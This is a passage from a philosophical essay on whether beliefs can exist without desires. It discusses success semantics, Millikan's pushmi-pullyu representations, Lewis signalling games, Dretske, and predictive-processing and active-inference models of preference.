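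Nanay himself responds by returning to simple cases, as Ramsey did, and applying the theory only to states that directly guide movement, such as the one that shapes a hand as it reaches for a cup. González de Prado Salas thinks that unexpected obstacles create problems for the theory even in these cases. A defender could also say that a belief's truth only makes success more likely. It surely does, but so do many other conditions, such as an unlocked cupboard, and most of them are not what the person believes.

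Weak beliefs raise a further problem. In an example from *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014), Ida believes something to degree 0.5 and accepts a free bet that pays her $500 if it is false. Her action succeeds if the belief is false, so the principle seems to give the belief the opposite of its actual content. Papineau responds by looking only at what people do when they hold a belief fully and act without uncertainty. This works for Ida, provided that her hesitant belief and the confident one are the same belief held with different strengths.

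### Beliefs about the remote past

Many beliefs never guide anyone's actions. A geologist might believe that a volcano erupted sixty million years ago and never act on that belief. Papineau points out that the theory requires only that her actions *would* succeed if she acted on the belief and it was true. Such beliefs can also have practical consequences when combined with others. If the volcano erupted then, there should be a layer of ash at a certain depth, so she will know where to drill.

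Some beliefs have no consequences for action. A man might believe that it rained on the site of his house on the day the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck. He could bet on it, but someone would have to judge the bet. If all he wants is the money, his bet will succeed if the judge agrees with him, whatever the weather was. On Whyte's principle, the belief would then seem to be about the judge.

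A more promising answer is that the parts of the belief get their content from other beliefs. The man has plenty of practical beliefs about rain and about his house, and he can combine the same ideas in a belief that has no practical use. Ramsey similarly holds that the meaning of a sentence must result from the meanings of its words. This answer seems right, but it implies that readiness to act helps give content to a person's beliefs taken together, and that a particular belief can have content without making its owner ready to do anything.

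### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, described in *Mental Reality* (1994), are a possible counterexample even to this weaker claim. They are intelligent beings, rooted to the ground, who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, but they lack the physical means to behave in any way and are not even disposed to behave. If such beings are possible, something can believe that a storm is coming without being ready to do anything.

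Strawson gives the Weather Watchers desires as well as beliefs. They can hope for sunshine and be disappointed when it rains. So the example is aimed at theories that tie the mind to behaviour, and it does not show that a mind could exist without wanting anything.

The earlier reply, that they would act if they could, does not help much, because what they would do depends as much on how they were wired to act as on what they already believe and want. If an engineer gave one of them an arm, she would have to decide which of its states should raise the arm and which should lower it, and different wiring would turn the same hope for sunshine into different movements.

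A better reply is that a Watcher may still act mentally. If it wants to know whether a storm is coming, it can turn its attention to the clouds in the west, and it will find out only if the storm does come from that direction or the clouds show that none is on its way. Its beliefs and desires would still combine to produce action, even though nobody could see the results. Strawson could stipulate that the Watchers are mentally passive too, and that thoughts simply occur to them. It would then be natural to say that a Watcher's thought is about rain because rain regularly causes the thought and disappoints the Watcher when it hoped for sunshine. This account explains what the Watcher's beliefs are about without appealing to how it uses them, but it also includes a desire.

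It is hard to know how much weight to give hypothetical creatures. A defender of success semantics can insist that their states are not beliefs, but it would be hard to say the same of a person who went on thinking after losing all power of movement. Her case is a weaker objection than theirs, because she once acted and may still be disposed to act, but it does make it less plausible that thought ends when the ability to move does.

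### Blanshard on what thought is after

Brand Blanshard, an American philosopher in the idealist tradition of Green and Royce, objected to the pragmatists for a different reason. In *The Nature of Thought* (1939), he argued that the aim of thought is understanding, not adjustment to our surroundings. A driver who knows that turning the key starts the engine has adjusted perfectly well, but she may still wonder why it works.

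In *Thought and Desire*, a chapter of *Reason and Goodness* (1961), Blanshard thinks that only necessary connections fully satisfy such curiosity, and that the mind looks for them from the beginning. If a child asks why a ball is red as well as round, the only answer is chance. If she asks why the cat purrs, she can learn that it is pleased, but then she can ask why it is pleased, and so on. Once she clearly sees why a ball takes up less room than a cube of the same width, she has nothing left to ask. The practical value of these connections does not explain why the mind looks for them, because the child could pack a box equally well if she knew that balls take up less room but not why.

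The pragmatist F. C. S. Schiller proposed that an argument is valid when it gives the thinker a feeling of satisfaction. Blanshard replies that a mathematician feels satisfied when she does because she has solved the problem, so the feeling isn't what makes the solution correct. This is a good reply to Schiller, but a follower of Peirce could still say that curiosity began as a useful habit, since people who ask why things work often find better ways of using them, and that it now continues even where it has no use. That is a claim about where curiosity came from, though, and the driver may still want only an explanation.

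Blanshard's objection is strong against James's claim that thinking exists only for the sake of action, but weaker against success semantics. As Papineau says, that theory is about what makes a belief true, and it is compatible with people wanting the truth for its own sake. Blanshard himself doesn't separate thought from desire, since he agrees with Green that to think is already to want an answer.

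However, if a mind wanted only to understand, its successes could not be what first gave its thoughts their content, as success semantics requires. A desire for a drink is fulfilled when the person gets a drink, and we can say what that involves without mentioning any of her beliefs. But a desire to know whether it is raining is fulfilled only when she has a true belief about the rain, so we must know which of her beliefs are about rain before we can tell whether she has succeeded.

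## Do the simplest representations both describe and command?

*Teleosemantics* is the theory that a state gets its content from the biological functions of the systems that produce and use it. Like success semantics, it links content to success, but here a mechanism succeeds when it does what natural selection or learning favoured it for doing. A kidney can succeed in filtering blood without anyone wanting it to. So a state might have content because of its use even in something that has no desires.

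But Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, argues in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) that the simplest states with content describe a situation and direct a response to it at the same time. If she is right, these states are not neutral reports.

### Producers, consumers and functions

For Millikan's purposes, a thing's function is the effect that explains why there are more things of its kind. Hearts pump and make noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so only the pumping is a function. A mechanism need not perform its function often. Millikan points out that an eye may blink uselessly many times for each blink that keeps something out, and the rare useful blinks still explain why we have the reflex. Because a mechanism can have a function and fail to perform it, this account leaves room for error.

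Marc Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (2014), illustrates the theory with beavers, which slap the water with their tails when danger approaches. Its account of what a slap represents has four steps:

1. There is a *producer*, the mechanism in one beaver that makes the slap.
2. There is a *consumer*, the mechanism in other beavers that responds to the slap and sends them into hiding.
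3. We ask how the consumer managed to help beavers on the occasions that led natural selection to favour it. Hiding wastes time that a beaver could spend feeding, so it helped only when there was danger about.
4. That condition, danger, is what the slap represents.

Millikan calls the answer to the third step a *Normal* explanation. The capital N signals that it concerns the cases in which the mechanism did its job, even if those cases were rare. A slap therefore still represents danger even if most slaps are false alarms. The explanation must also be the least detailed one available, because otherwise the slap would represent the fact that gravity had stayed constant as well as the danger.

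This account rejects content that is independent of use, since what the slap represents depends on what the other beavers use it for. A common objection is that it makes content depend too much on history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact copy of him. The copy would talk like him, but its brain would have no evolutionary past, so on this account it would at first have no beliefs or desires. Many people find this implausible. Millikan can reply that the copy's heart would have no function either, and that intuitions about such a creature are weak evidence.

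### The bee dance

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances on the comb, waggling as it runs in a straight line. The angle between this line and the vertical matches the angle between the directions of the nectar and the sun, and the waggle is longer when the flight is longer. The producer is the mechanism that shapes the dance. The consumers are the mechanisms that steer the bees following the dance, and their function is to get those bees to nectar. They do this in the normal way only if there is nectar at the distance and in the direction that correspond to the dance, so the dance describes nectar as being there.

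Millikan thinks the dance also has directive content. She calls a representation directive if it has the function of guiding its users to bring about what it represents, as a blueprint guides builders. Each dance guides bees to a particular place, and a different dance would have guided them elsewhere.

The dance's descriptive and directive contents can fail separately. If a beekeeper removes a dish of sugar water while the forager is still dancing, the bees that follow the dance go where it directs them and find nothing. The directive is fulfilled, but the description is wrong. If the dish is still there and a gale blows the bees off course, the description is correct but the bees don't reach the place the dance directs them to.

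Millikan names such states after the pushmi-pullyu, a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A plainer name is *two-way* representations. Another of her examples is the call a hen makes when she finds food, which describes where the food is and directs the chicks to come and eat.

### Why a two-way state is not a fact plus an order

Millikan denies that the hen's call is a report and an order joined together. If the chicks had a belief that there was food by the gate and a separate desire to eat, they would have to combine the two to work out what to do. She assumes, reasonably, that the call makes them approach directly, without any such inference.

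In 2020, Bauer suggested a way to tell a two-way state from a conjunction: a creature that believes a conjunction can use one half without the other. A chick that can only come running has no separate half to use. If it could detach the thought that there is food by the gate and combine it with the thought that the farmer is wherever the food is, it could conclude that the farmer is by the gate.

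By contrast, a woman can use her belief that her umbrella is in the hall cupboard in several ways. In Millikan's examples, it can help her stay dry or work out whether a friend has returned the umbrella. The belief has no single built-in use, so it is useless to her unless she has goals and can infer what they require. A representation of a goal is equally useless without any facts. Millikan concludes that an animal must be capable of practical inference before it can benefit from purely descriptive or purely directive states. She therefore expects beliefs and desires to have evolved after two-way states, much as an all-purpose organ may evolve into several specialised ones.

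This is a serious argument against a desire-free mind. If describing the world is useful only to a creature with goals, natural selection is unlikely to produce a creature that has beliefs but no desires. But even if beliefs arise only in creatures with goals, they could outlast those goals. On Millikan's own theory, a belief can keep its function when it no longer performs it, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping. A woman who lost every desire overnight would therefore still have a belief about her umbrella. The goals that make a description useful might even belong to someone else, as when a lookout only reports what it sees to others who will act on it.

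The line between two-way states and separate beliefs and desires is also blurred. A chick that has just eaten may ignore the call, which makes the call look like a report and hunger look like the desire. Artiga describes a similar case, a rat that presses a lever when a light comes on, but only if it is hungry. Millikan would still count the rat's response to the light as two-way, presumably because hunger only switches one fixed response on or off. That seems fair for one response, but a rat with twenty responses switched on and off this way would behave much like one that combines facts with goals, and it is hard to say at what point the description should change.

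Millikan finds two-way states in people too. If a man intends to drive to Leeds on Friday, the intention makes him get into the car, and he can also rely on it when he tells the plumber he won't be home. She argues that it would waste space for his brain to store a second copy as a prediction. This is plausible for firm plans, but she assumes that nobody can sincerely intend to do something without believing that they will do it. A smoker who intends to give up on Monday while expecting to fail is at least an apparent exception.

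A better example may be the parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" to a child who is doing just that. The remark leads the child both to expect certain behaviour from people and to behave that way. Millikan thinks much unreflective thinking about social roles both describes and directs behaviour in this way.

### Artiga's argument

Artiga argues that if the simplest representations are two-way, Millikan cannot explain how any others came to be purely descriptive. In simplified form, his argument is:

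1. Every representation stands between a producer and a consumer with the functions described above.
2. So for every representation there is a condition that explains the consumer's past successes, and an effect that the representation has the function of leading the consumer to produce.
3. A representation describes that condition.
4. A representation commands that effect.

It follows that every representation both describes and commands. The woman's belief about her umbrella helps her decision-making do its job, so it leads to some effects that it has the function of producing, and by the fourth premise it commands those effects. Because the premises define what a representation *is*, they imply that there could not be a purely descriptive belief or a purely directive desire. But Millikan had hoped to explain how beliefs and desires arose from the division of two-way states.

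Artiga does not decide which premise to drop, but he describes a simpler theory that drops the fourth. On this theory, the bee dance describes where the nectar is, and the bees' flight to it is merely something they do with that description. A defender of neutral representation would welcome this result. The simpler theory has no account of purely directive states such as desires, but Artiga thinks Millikan's theory cannot explain them either.

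Millikan replied that Artiga had misunderstood her and left out central features of her theory that are incompatible with his argument. She should reject his fourth premise as worded, because her definition of a directive is narrower than the one it uses. For her, a directive has to guide its users to the outcome it represents. Variations in the dance correspond to variations in where the bees go, whereas variations in the woman's belief about the umbrella correspond to where the umbrella is and not, in the same way, to anything she will do.

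This reply relies heavily on the correspondence between representations and what they represent. Shea, in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, asks whether these correspondences explain anything substantive in Millikan's theory. If they don't, she needs some other reason to deny that a representation with the function of causing an effect thereby commands it.

Bauer would keep the two-way states and, if necessary, give up the theory of content in the first three premises. He thinks the case for two-way states does not depend on any particular theory of content, because we need them to explain how simple organisms adapt to their surroundings without inference. If Millikan's theory implies that all representations are two-way, he counts that against the theory. But he doubts that two-way states explain much about perception, human thought or the signals of complex animals. He also thinks that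 these states, which most clearly combine describing with commanding, are borderline representations at best because they work without inference.

### A game with two flags

David Lewis's signalling games, from his book *Convention* (1969), are a simple way to test when a signal describes and when it commands. Suppose a lookout on a cliff can see whether the tide is in, and a fisherman in the village cannot. The lookout can raise a red flag or a blue one, and the fisherman can go out or stay at home. Each scores 1 if the fisherman goes out when the tide is in or stays at home when it is out, and 0 otherwise. High and low tide are equally likely.

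If the fisherman ignores the flags, they score 1/2 on average. If the lookout raises the red flag exactly when the tide is in, and the fisherman goes out exactly when he sees red, they always score 1. Neither can do better by changing alone, and if only the lookout swapped the colours, their score would fall to 0. If the fisherman also swapped his responses, they would always score 1 again, so the pairing of red with high tide is arbitrary.

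The red flag can be translated equally well as "the tide is in", because the lookout raises it exactly when the tide is in, or as "go out", because the fisherman then goes out. State, signal and act always occur together, so no amount of watching the lookout and the fisherman will favour one translation over the other. Lewis noticed this. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) points out that the meanings that evolve in standard models still seem to be hybrids of assertions and directives, as Millikan would expect.

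Now add a cockle-picker, who works on the sand and needs the tide to be out.

| State | Flag | Fisherman | Cockle-picker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tide in | Red | Goes out | Stays at home |
| Tide out | Blue | Stays at home | Goes out |

"Go out" is now the wrong translation of the red flag for her, and "stay at home" is wrong for him, but "the tide is in" is right for both. Seeing the red flag removes all uncertainty about the tide, which is one bit of information, but none about whether one of the two, picked at random, will go out, since the chance is 1/2 both before and after.

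The flag still settles what each of them will do, so someone could translate it as "fishermen, go out; cockle-pickers, stay at home", which fits everything that has happened so far. But if a bather and a geologist start to use the flags, we have to add two clauses to the order, while the report, "the tide is in", stays the same. The report is also better for predicting what people will do when their needs change. If the fisherman develops a bad back and wants to go out only when he can walk across the sand, we can work out from the report that he will stay at home, whereas from the order we would wrongly predict that he will go out.

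Conversely, a signal is better read as a command when it has several possible causes but prompts only one response. If the lookout raises the red flag for a shoal of mackerel, a drifting boat or a swimmer in trouble, and everyone who sees it puts to sea, "put to sea" is a much better translation than a list of reasons for raising the flag.

Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary explanations of indicatives and imperatives*, explores whether signalling games can distinguish reports from orders at a fundamental level. He looks at whether the receiver deliberates, by which he means only that some process takes in information and eventually produces an output such as a decision. A fisherman who always goes out when the flag is red is following an order. If he also considers the wind and the state of his nets, the flag is closer to a report. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description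 Challenge*, counts Lewis, Huttegger and Kevin Zollman, in work from 2011, among those who think a representation is more directive the more tightly it is connected to behaviour. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, divides earlier work on the distinction into models of how agents process signals and models of the information signals carry. The cockle-picker's arrival changes what an observer can learn about behaviour from the red flag, even if neither villager deliberates.

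Kim Sterelny applies a similar idea to states inside an animal. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), he calls a representation *decoupled* if it tracks some feature of the world but does not have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. A person with many desires can use the same belief about the tide whether she wants to fish, swim or pick cockles, so there is good reason to treat it as a description.

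Artiga doubts that decoupling removes the command. He imagines that when beavers hear a slap, some hide, others flee, others guard the burrow and a few stop to think. The slap still represents danger, because all these responses helped beavers only when there was danger. But then, he argues, the slap has the function of producing a definite set of effects, and it commands that set.

Artiga is right that there must be such a set, but it is too broad to count as the content of a command, because an order to hide, flee, fight or think would not guide a beaver towards any of them. He allows that the commands in decoupled states may be much less definite than those in simple ones. He still fairly challenges Millikan to find an objective difference between simple and complex states that explains why only the simple ones command.

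### Dretske on information before use

Fred Dretske gives a different account of the origin of representation, in which a state carries information before it guides anything. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he starts with *indication*, where one thing indicates another if, in the circumstances, the first would not happen without the second. A strip made of two metals bends as it warms, so its curvature indicates the temperature even when the strip is lying in a drawer. An engineer can then wire the strip to a boiler so that it turns on the heating when the room gets cold, and she chooses the strip because it indicates the temperature.

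In an animal, learning can connect an internal state to behavior. Suppose a young bird eats a striped caterpillar and gets sick. Some state of its visual system already indicated stripes of that kind, and through learning that state now causes the bird to turn away. According to Dretske, the state thereby acquires the *function* of indicating such caterpillars, and it represents them only once it has that function.

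Dretske can accept that a state carries information without having a use, but not that it has content, in the sense that matters here, without one. His account therefore does not defend neutrality, even though it puts information first and control of movement second. The curve of the strip in the drawer indicates the temperature but does not yet represent it, because the curve cannot be mistaken. If a magnet bends the strip, the curve just stops indicating temperature. A state can misrepresent only if it has the function of indicating something and fails to do so. In the bird, the state acquires that function by taking on a role in controlling behaviour. This kind of learning also requires some results to be good or bad for the bird.

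Millikan objects that carrying information cannot be a function, since a state's function is one of its effects, and the information it carries depends on its causes. Dretske could answer that the function belongs to the mechanism that produces the state, and that this function is to produce the state when the right condition holds.

Karen Neander develops this approach further by considering only the function of the producer. A frog will snap at a fly, but also at a pellet flicked past its nose. If content depends on the consumer, the state that triggers the snap represents food, and so it misrepresents the pellet. But the state may represent only something small, dark and moving if its content depends on what the producer has the function of detecting, and in that case it represents the pellet correctly. Neander's description of the content does not mention eating. However, the frog has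 the detector only because small, dark, moving things were usually food, so the frog's needs explain why the state has any content, even if they don't determine what that content is.

### When does a state command anything?

Millikan is willing to find commands in very simple creatures. Ward is much more sparing, and thinks that many states that shape behaviour, which Ward calls *triggers*, do not represent anything to be done. A heartbeat sends oxygen round the body, but nobody thinks it orders the blood to deliver oxygen. Similarly, a nerve cell in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract without representing the contraction.

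On her account, a directive state is a representation only if it could bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. A state of the premotor cortex, a part of the brain that prepares movements, can lead a monkey to grasp things with different fingers and from different starting positions. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. In such cases, the outcome is worth mentioning because it explains how such varied movements lead to the same result. When a state only ever produces one movement, an ordinary causal explanation is enough. The state's contribution must also be specific to the outcome. Parts of the brain that keep a person upright help her throw a ball, but they don't represent throwing it.

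The bee dance passes this test, because the bees that follow it adjust their flight to the wind. The hen's call passes if the chicks would go round a bucket to reach her. Artiga's example of the red-backed salamander probably fails. When the salamander smells a snake, an internal state makes it search less for food. If that is all the state can do, it triggers caution without commanding it. If Ward is right, the fourth premise of Artiga's argument is false, because a state can have the function of leading a consumer to do something without representing what is to be done.

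Ward seems to contradict the theorists of signalling games. They say that a signal is a command when it always leads to the same act, but she says that a state that can produce only one behaviour is not a representation at all. She replies that they assume a signal has content and ask which kind, while she asks what gives a directive state any content. The two views are also compatible if we distinguish outcomes from behaviours. The command "Be at the harbour by noon" fixes an outcome but leaves the fisherman free to walk or cycle. The report "The tide is in" leaves even the outcome open, since he might prefer to stay in bed. This is the kind of objective difference that Artiga asked for, although it separates flexible commands from reports rather than simple states from complex ones.

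Ward's main difficulty is deciding when two behaviours are different. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if these count as different ways of circulating blood, the heart passes her test. She suggests that the purposes of an explanation could settle which differences matter, or that two behaviours are different only if the system that uses the state treats them as different. On the first suggestion, whether something is a representation depends on scientists' interests, and Ward admits that the second may be circular. Other accounts that rely on flexibility have a similar problem. For example, if a tiny change in viewing angle counts as a new stimulus, almost any response of the eye will seem to stay constant as the stimulus changes.

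Even a state that both describes and directs need not contradict Hume's claim that belief alone cannot motivate. When a bee follows a dance, it enters a state that disposes it to reach a certain place and makes it correct its course on the way. Since the state directs the bee towards an outcome, it is a desire in the broad sense, and it moves the bee without help from a second state. That would refute Hume's claim only if the state were also a belief, and Millikan reserves "belief" for descriptive states that an animal can combine with separate goals.

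## Can a brain that only predicts do without desires?

Millikan thinks that states which both describe and direct came first, and that beliefs, which describe, and desires, which direct, separated later. According to *predictive processing*, a family of theories in cognitive science, the human brain may never have separated the two functions. On these theories, the brain constantly predicts its incoming sensory signals, and perceiving and acting are two ways of reducing the error in its predictions. Dewhurst, in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, notes that Andy Clark, a philosopher who has done much to develop this approach, compares such predictions to Millikan's states that both describe and direct.

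Suppose a woman reaches into her bag, expecting to feel her keys, and touches something flat and smooth. She can remove the prediction error in two ways. She can revise her prediction and recognise her phone, which is perception, or she can keep the prediction and move her hand until she feels the keys, which is action. Proponents call the second way *active inference*.

Which of these happens depends on *precision*, the weight that the brain gives to a prediction or a signal according to how reliable it estimates it to be. In the simplest models, the brain's new estimate is an average of the two, weighted by precision. Say that a man's hand is resting on a table and his brain predicts the sensations of a hand 30 centimetres above it. If the signals from his arm have a precision of 9 and the prediction has a precision of 1, the new estimate of the hand's height is:

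(1 × 30 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 3 centimetres

His brain gives up most of the prediction, and the hand stays where it is. If we swap the precisions, the estimate becomes 27 centimetres. The brain now gives little weight to the evidence that the hand is on the table, and the remaining error will disappear only if the hand rises. Reflexes in the spinal cord then contract the muscles until the signals match the prediction.

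On this account, the man raises his hand because his brain predicts that it is already raised, and he needs no separate desire for it to be raised. Jakob Hohwy, another leading proponent, writes that reducing prediction error is what drives action, "rather than what the agent wants to do". If all action works like this, inertness is false, because a prediction moves the man without a desire.

### The dark room

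If brains only reduce prediction error, it is puzzling that people don't find a dark, silent room and stay there. In *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, Clark himself describes the worry that a predictive brain would seek out quiet corners where it could correctly predict darkness, silence and lack of food. In 1992, the mathematician David Mumford had similarly compared a cortex that predicted the world perfectly to one in Nirvana, though he did not mean this as an objection. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that the problem is serious and that the proposed solutions either do not fit the evidence or require too much computation.

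*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* sets out the standard reply, that the objection misunderstands "surprise". In the technical sense, an event is surprising to the extent that it is improbable under the creature's own model of the world. Natural selection has given people models on which dehydration and low blood sugar are very improbable. After two days in the dark room, a person would therefore be surprised by their thirst, even though the darkness no longer surprised them. Other animals could have different models, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* suggests that a bat might not mind the room.

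This explains why people leave, but it relies on some unusual predictions. A woman lost in the mountains has excellent evidence that she is hungry and will stay hungry, yet for her to keep looking for food, her brain has to keep predicting a full stomach. Proponents call such predictions "optimistic" or "stubborn", and one proponent, Wanja Wiese, accepts that acting well requires the brain to systematically misrepresent its surroundings. But a state that persists against the evidence and makes a person change the world to match it is very close to what Smith meant by a desire, so the reply may only have renamed desires.

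In *Beyond desire?* (2019), Clark keeps the word "desire" and argues that desires are webs of prior "beliefs" that shape the brain's predictions, and that a single kind of state plays the roles of both belief and desire. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) explain in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that, on his view, the brain predicts what it would observe if it had already acted, and acting removes the resulting error. For example, a man who wants to run a marathon in April expects to be at the start line, so he also expects to train on Tuesdays and to be out of bed when the alarm goes off. If he is still in bed when it goes off on Tuesday morning, that last prediction is false, and he removes the error by getting up.

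People can want things they don't expect, which is a problem for the view that the brain only predicts. A man might want to run a marathon and think, given the state of his knee, that he probably won't. Clark could say that he has two predictions, one that guides his training and another that reflects what the doctor told him. That seems right, but then the two predictions differ in just the way a desire and a belief do.

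Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, raise the same problem for a single movement. One state cannot represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be holding a mug. The brain cannot solve this by increasing the precision of the prediction, because precision is zero-sum, and giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. On this theory, then, the brain must play down signals from the arm until the movement is complete. But if something knocks a person's arm off course as she reaches, she can correct the movement on the way, which requires knowing where her hand is.

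Clark has some evidence for his view, since studies suggest that this playing down of sensation is disrupted in movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. He could also say that the brain predicts at many levels, and that one level can track the hand while another predicts the mug. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels may not distinguish what is the case from what the person wants, and object only to the claim that no level makes this distinction. They add that some people with addictions feel driven to take a drug they don't expect to enjoy, and that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel a strong urge to do things they believe will have no effect. These conditions would be hard to describe or treat if expecting and wanting were the same state.

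### Thirst and contaminated water

A brain that acts on predictions it can't easily revise also has trouble changing what it wants. Klein develops this objection in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021). The paper starts from Lewis's view that any values can be combined with any credences, which is close to what I have called independence. Junker and colleagues restate the objection using the example of a woman whose brain predicts that she drinks water when she is thirsty.

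This prediction has to resist revision if it is to make her drink. If it responded to evidence in the normal way, a long walk without water would count against it, and she would become less inclined to look for a drink the longer she went without one. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction should change at once. So the same prediction must resist revision to drive action, yet be open to revision for her to learn that something is no longer worth having.

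Her brain could instead predict that she drinks when she is thirsty *unless the water is contaminated*. But she also won't drink if she is fasting before an operation, a child needs the water more, or the glass belongs to someone else. Her brain is unlikely to come with a complete list of such exceptions. According to Klein, a Humean can explain the case more easily, because her other beliefs can stay as they are while her preferences change.

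I am not sure that the contaminated water example shows this. On the usual Humean description, the woman still wants to quench her thirst and stay healthy, but her belief about what the water will do to her has changed. A defender of predictive processing can give a similar account. Her brain can keep a few predictions fixed, such as that she is healthy and not thirsty, and freely revise its predictions about which drinks will make them true. Klein's dilemma is more convincing when there is a change in what someone wants for its own sake. Someone who loved oysters might get sick from a bad one and no longer be able to bear the taste. Here the prediction that resists revision has to change, and it is hard to see how one meal could change it if it was resistant enough to make her go looking for oysters.

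Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, think a good account of desire starts from the idea that the brain prioritises some predictions over others. This would explain why thirst can override an interest in the crossword. But something has to set the priorities, and Junker and colleagues warn that if the person adjusts them as she sees fit, the theory already presupposes her desires. A fall in the water content of her blood could instead raise the priority of drinking automatically. But then a bodily state favours one outcome over others, which is a desire in the broad sense, or at least the beginning of one.

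Junker and colleagues also discuss Buridan's donkey, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and must choose one or starve. If its predictions that it will eat from the left bale and from the right bale are equally precise, neither can determine what it does. But this does not help the Humean, because the donkey's desires for the two bales are equally strong too. Junker and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers take such cases to show that we need intentions as well as beliefs and desires.

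### Scoring plans

The theory changed in 2015, when the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues published a model of an agent that compares plans before it acts. The agent gives each plan a score, its *expected free energy*, and tends to choose plans with low scores. In its simplest form, the score has two parts:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

*Risk* measures how far the outcomes the agent predicts from a plan differ from those it prefers. *Ambiguity* measures how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew what situation it was in. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, also include terms that favour plans from which the agent would learn how its environment works, but we can leave those out here.

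Imagine an agent in a building where every room is either red or blue. The lights are good, so it always sees the true colour and there is no ambiguity. The model expresses preferences as probabilities, and this agent's preferred outcomes are red with probability 0.9 and blue with probability 0.1. It can take either of two corridors. To get the risk of each, we take the predicted probability of each colour, multiply it by the natural logarithm of that probability divided by the preferred one, and add up the results:

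Left corridor: 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36

Right corridor: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.15

The probability of choosing a plan is proportional to exp(−precision × score), where the precision controls how decisive the agent is.

| Plan | Predicted red | Predicted blue | Risk | Chance of choosing it at precision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left corridor | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.36 | 23% |
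| Right corridor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 77% |

At a precision of 2, the agent would take the right corridor about 92% of the time.

Suppose there are two other corridors, and the agent predicts red with probability 0.5 from each. The first leads to a red room or a blue one, with equal chances. The second always leads to the same room, where a broken lamp shines red or blue at random. Both have a risk of 0.51, but the second also has an ambiguity of 0.69, because even an agent that knows it is in that room can't predict which colour it will see. At precision 1, the agent is therefore twice as likely to choose the first. It can then work out which room it is in from the colour it sees, but it would learn nothing from the colour of the broken lamp.

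Under these preferences, a corridor that is certain to lead to a red room has a risk of 0.11, while one that leads to a red room nine times in ten has a risk of 0, because it matches the preferred probabilities exactly. Most people who preferred red rooms would choose the certain corridor. So the 0.9 doesn't measure the agent's desire for red in the way that Lewis's V measures desire. Modellers can largely avoid this problem by giving nearly all the probability to one outcome, which Torresan and colleagues call a hard goal.

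### Where the model keeps its preferences

Junker and colleagues argue that these newer models contain desires, whatever their designers call them. The model keeps the agent's information in separate tables of numbers, or matrices:

- **A** gives the probability of each observation in each situation, such as how likely the agent is to see red in a certain room.
- **B** gives the probability that each action will lead from one situation to another.
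- **C** gives the agent's preferred outcomes.

The agent learns A and B from experience. In the usual models, it does not learn C, which the modeller fixes in advance.

They illustrate this with an agent that prefers seeing red and explores a world in which everything is blue. As it learns that it will see blue wherever it goes, A changes but C stays the same, so the agent expects blue and still prefers red. An agent that acted on stubborn predictions would have to go on expecting red. With the preferences from my example, every plan open to this agent now has a risk of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, so its preference for red no longer favours any plan over another. That seems a fair model of wanting something you know you can't have.

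C can be called a desire because the agent uses it as a standard for choosing actions and evidence about the world does not change it. A and B do change with evidence, and they motivate nothing by themselves, at least as far as risk is concerned. The model therefore supports inertness, and since a modeller can combine any C with any A and B, it supports independence too. Neither result is very surprising, because the designers built the tables separately. It is still significant that the distinction between belief and desire came back when modellers tried to explain planning, since people used to cite predictive processing as a theory that had eliminated it.

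What an agent wants can still affect what it comes to believe. Torresan and colleagues trained simulated agents to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one in four moves. Of the 256 possible plans, six succeed. Some agents had a separate strict goal for each step, and from the eighth attempt onwards all of these reached the corner every time, but they kept to one path and learned less about the grid. Agents that had only the final goal made more mistakes but eventually discovered all six paths. This influence of goals on learning is compatible with belief and desire being independent.

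Sajid and colleagues let the agent learn C from experience, much as it learns A and B. Their agent comes to prefer the outcomes it has observed most often. Junker and colleagues imagine it in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and so starts to favour it. It then sees itself eating spaghetti more and more, and ends up eating it every night for the rest of its life. In one of Sajid and colleagues' simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out the obstacles.

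People sometimes grow fond of what they are used to, but they also get bored with it, and they can dislike a new dish after one mouthful. The more basic objection is that if the same evidence updates C and the other tables by the same rule, the agent will end up wanting whatever it expects, and the theory faces Klein's dilemma again. Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory needs a different way of learning what is valuable, such as the reward signals in reinforcement learning, and then it can no longer explain everything in the mind by one kind of inference.

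### Is a preference just another belief?

Some of the modellers reject this interpretation. In a 2022 textbook that Junker and colleagues quote, Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston hold that preferring a course of action is just having a belief about what one will do and encounter. Formally, C is a prior belief, a probability distribution the agent has before it observes anything. On this view, the agent in the blue world expects to see red, rather than wanting to, because of the kind of creature it is.

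Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" here is a technical term for any probability distribution, whatever its direction of fit. This seems to me to settle the matter. Two tables can both contain probabilities even though the agent revises one to fit the world and uses the other to choose what to do, just as the shopper's list and the detective's can both contain "butter".

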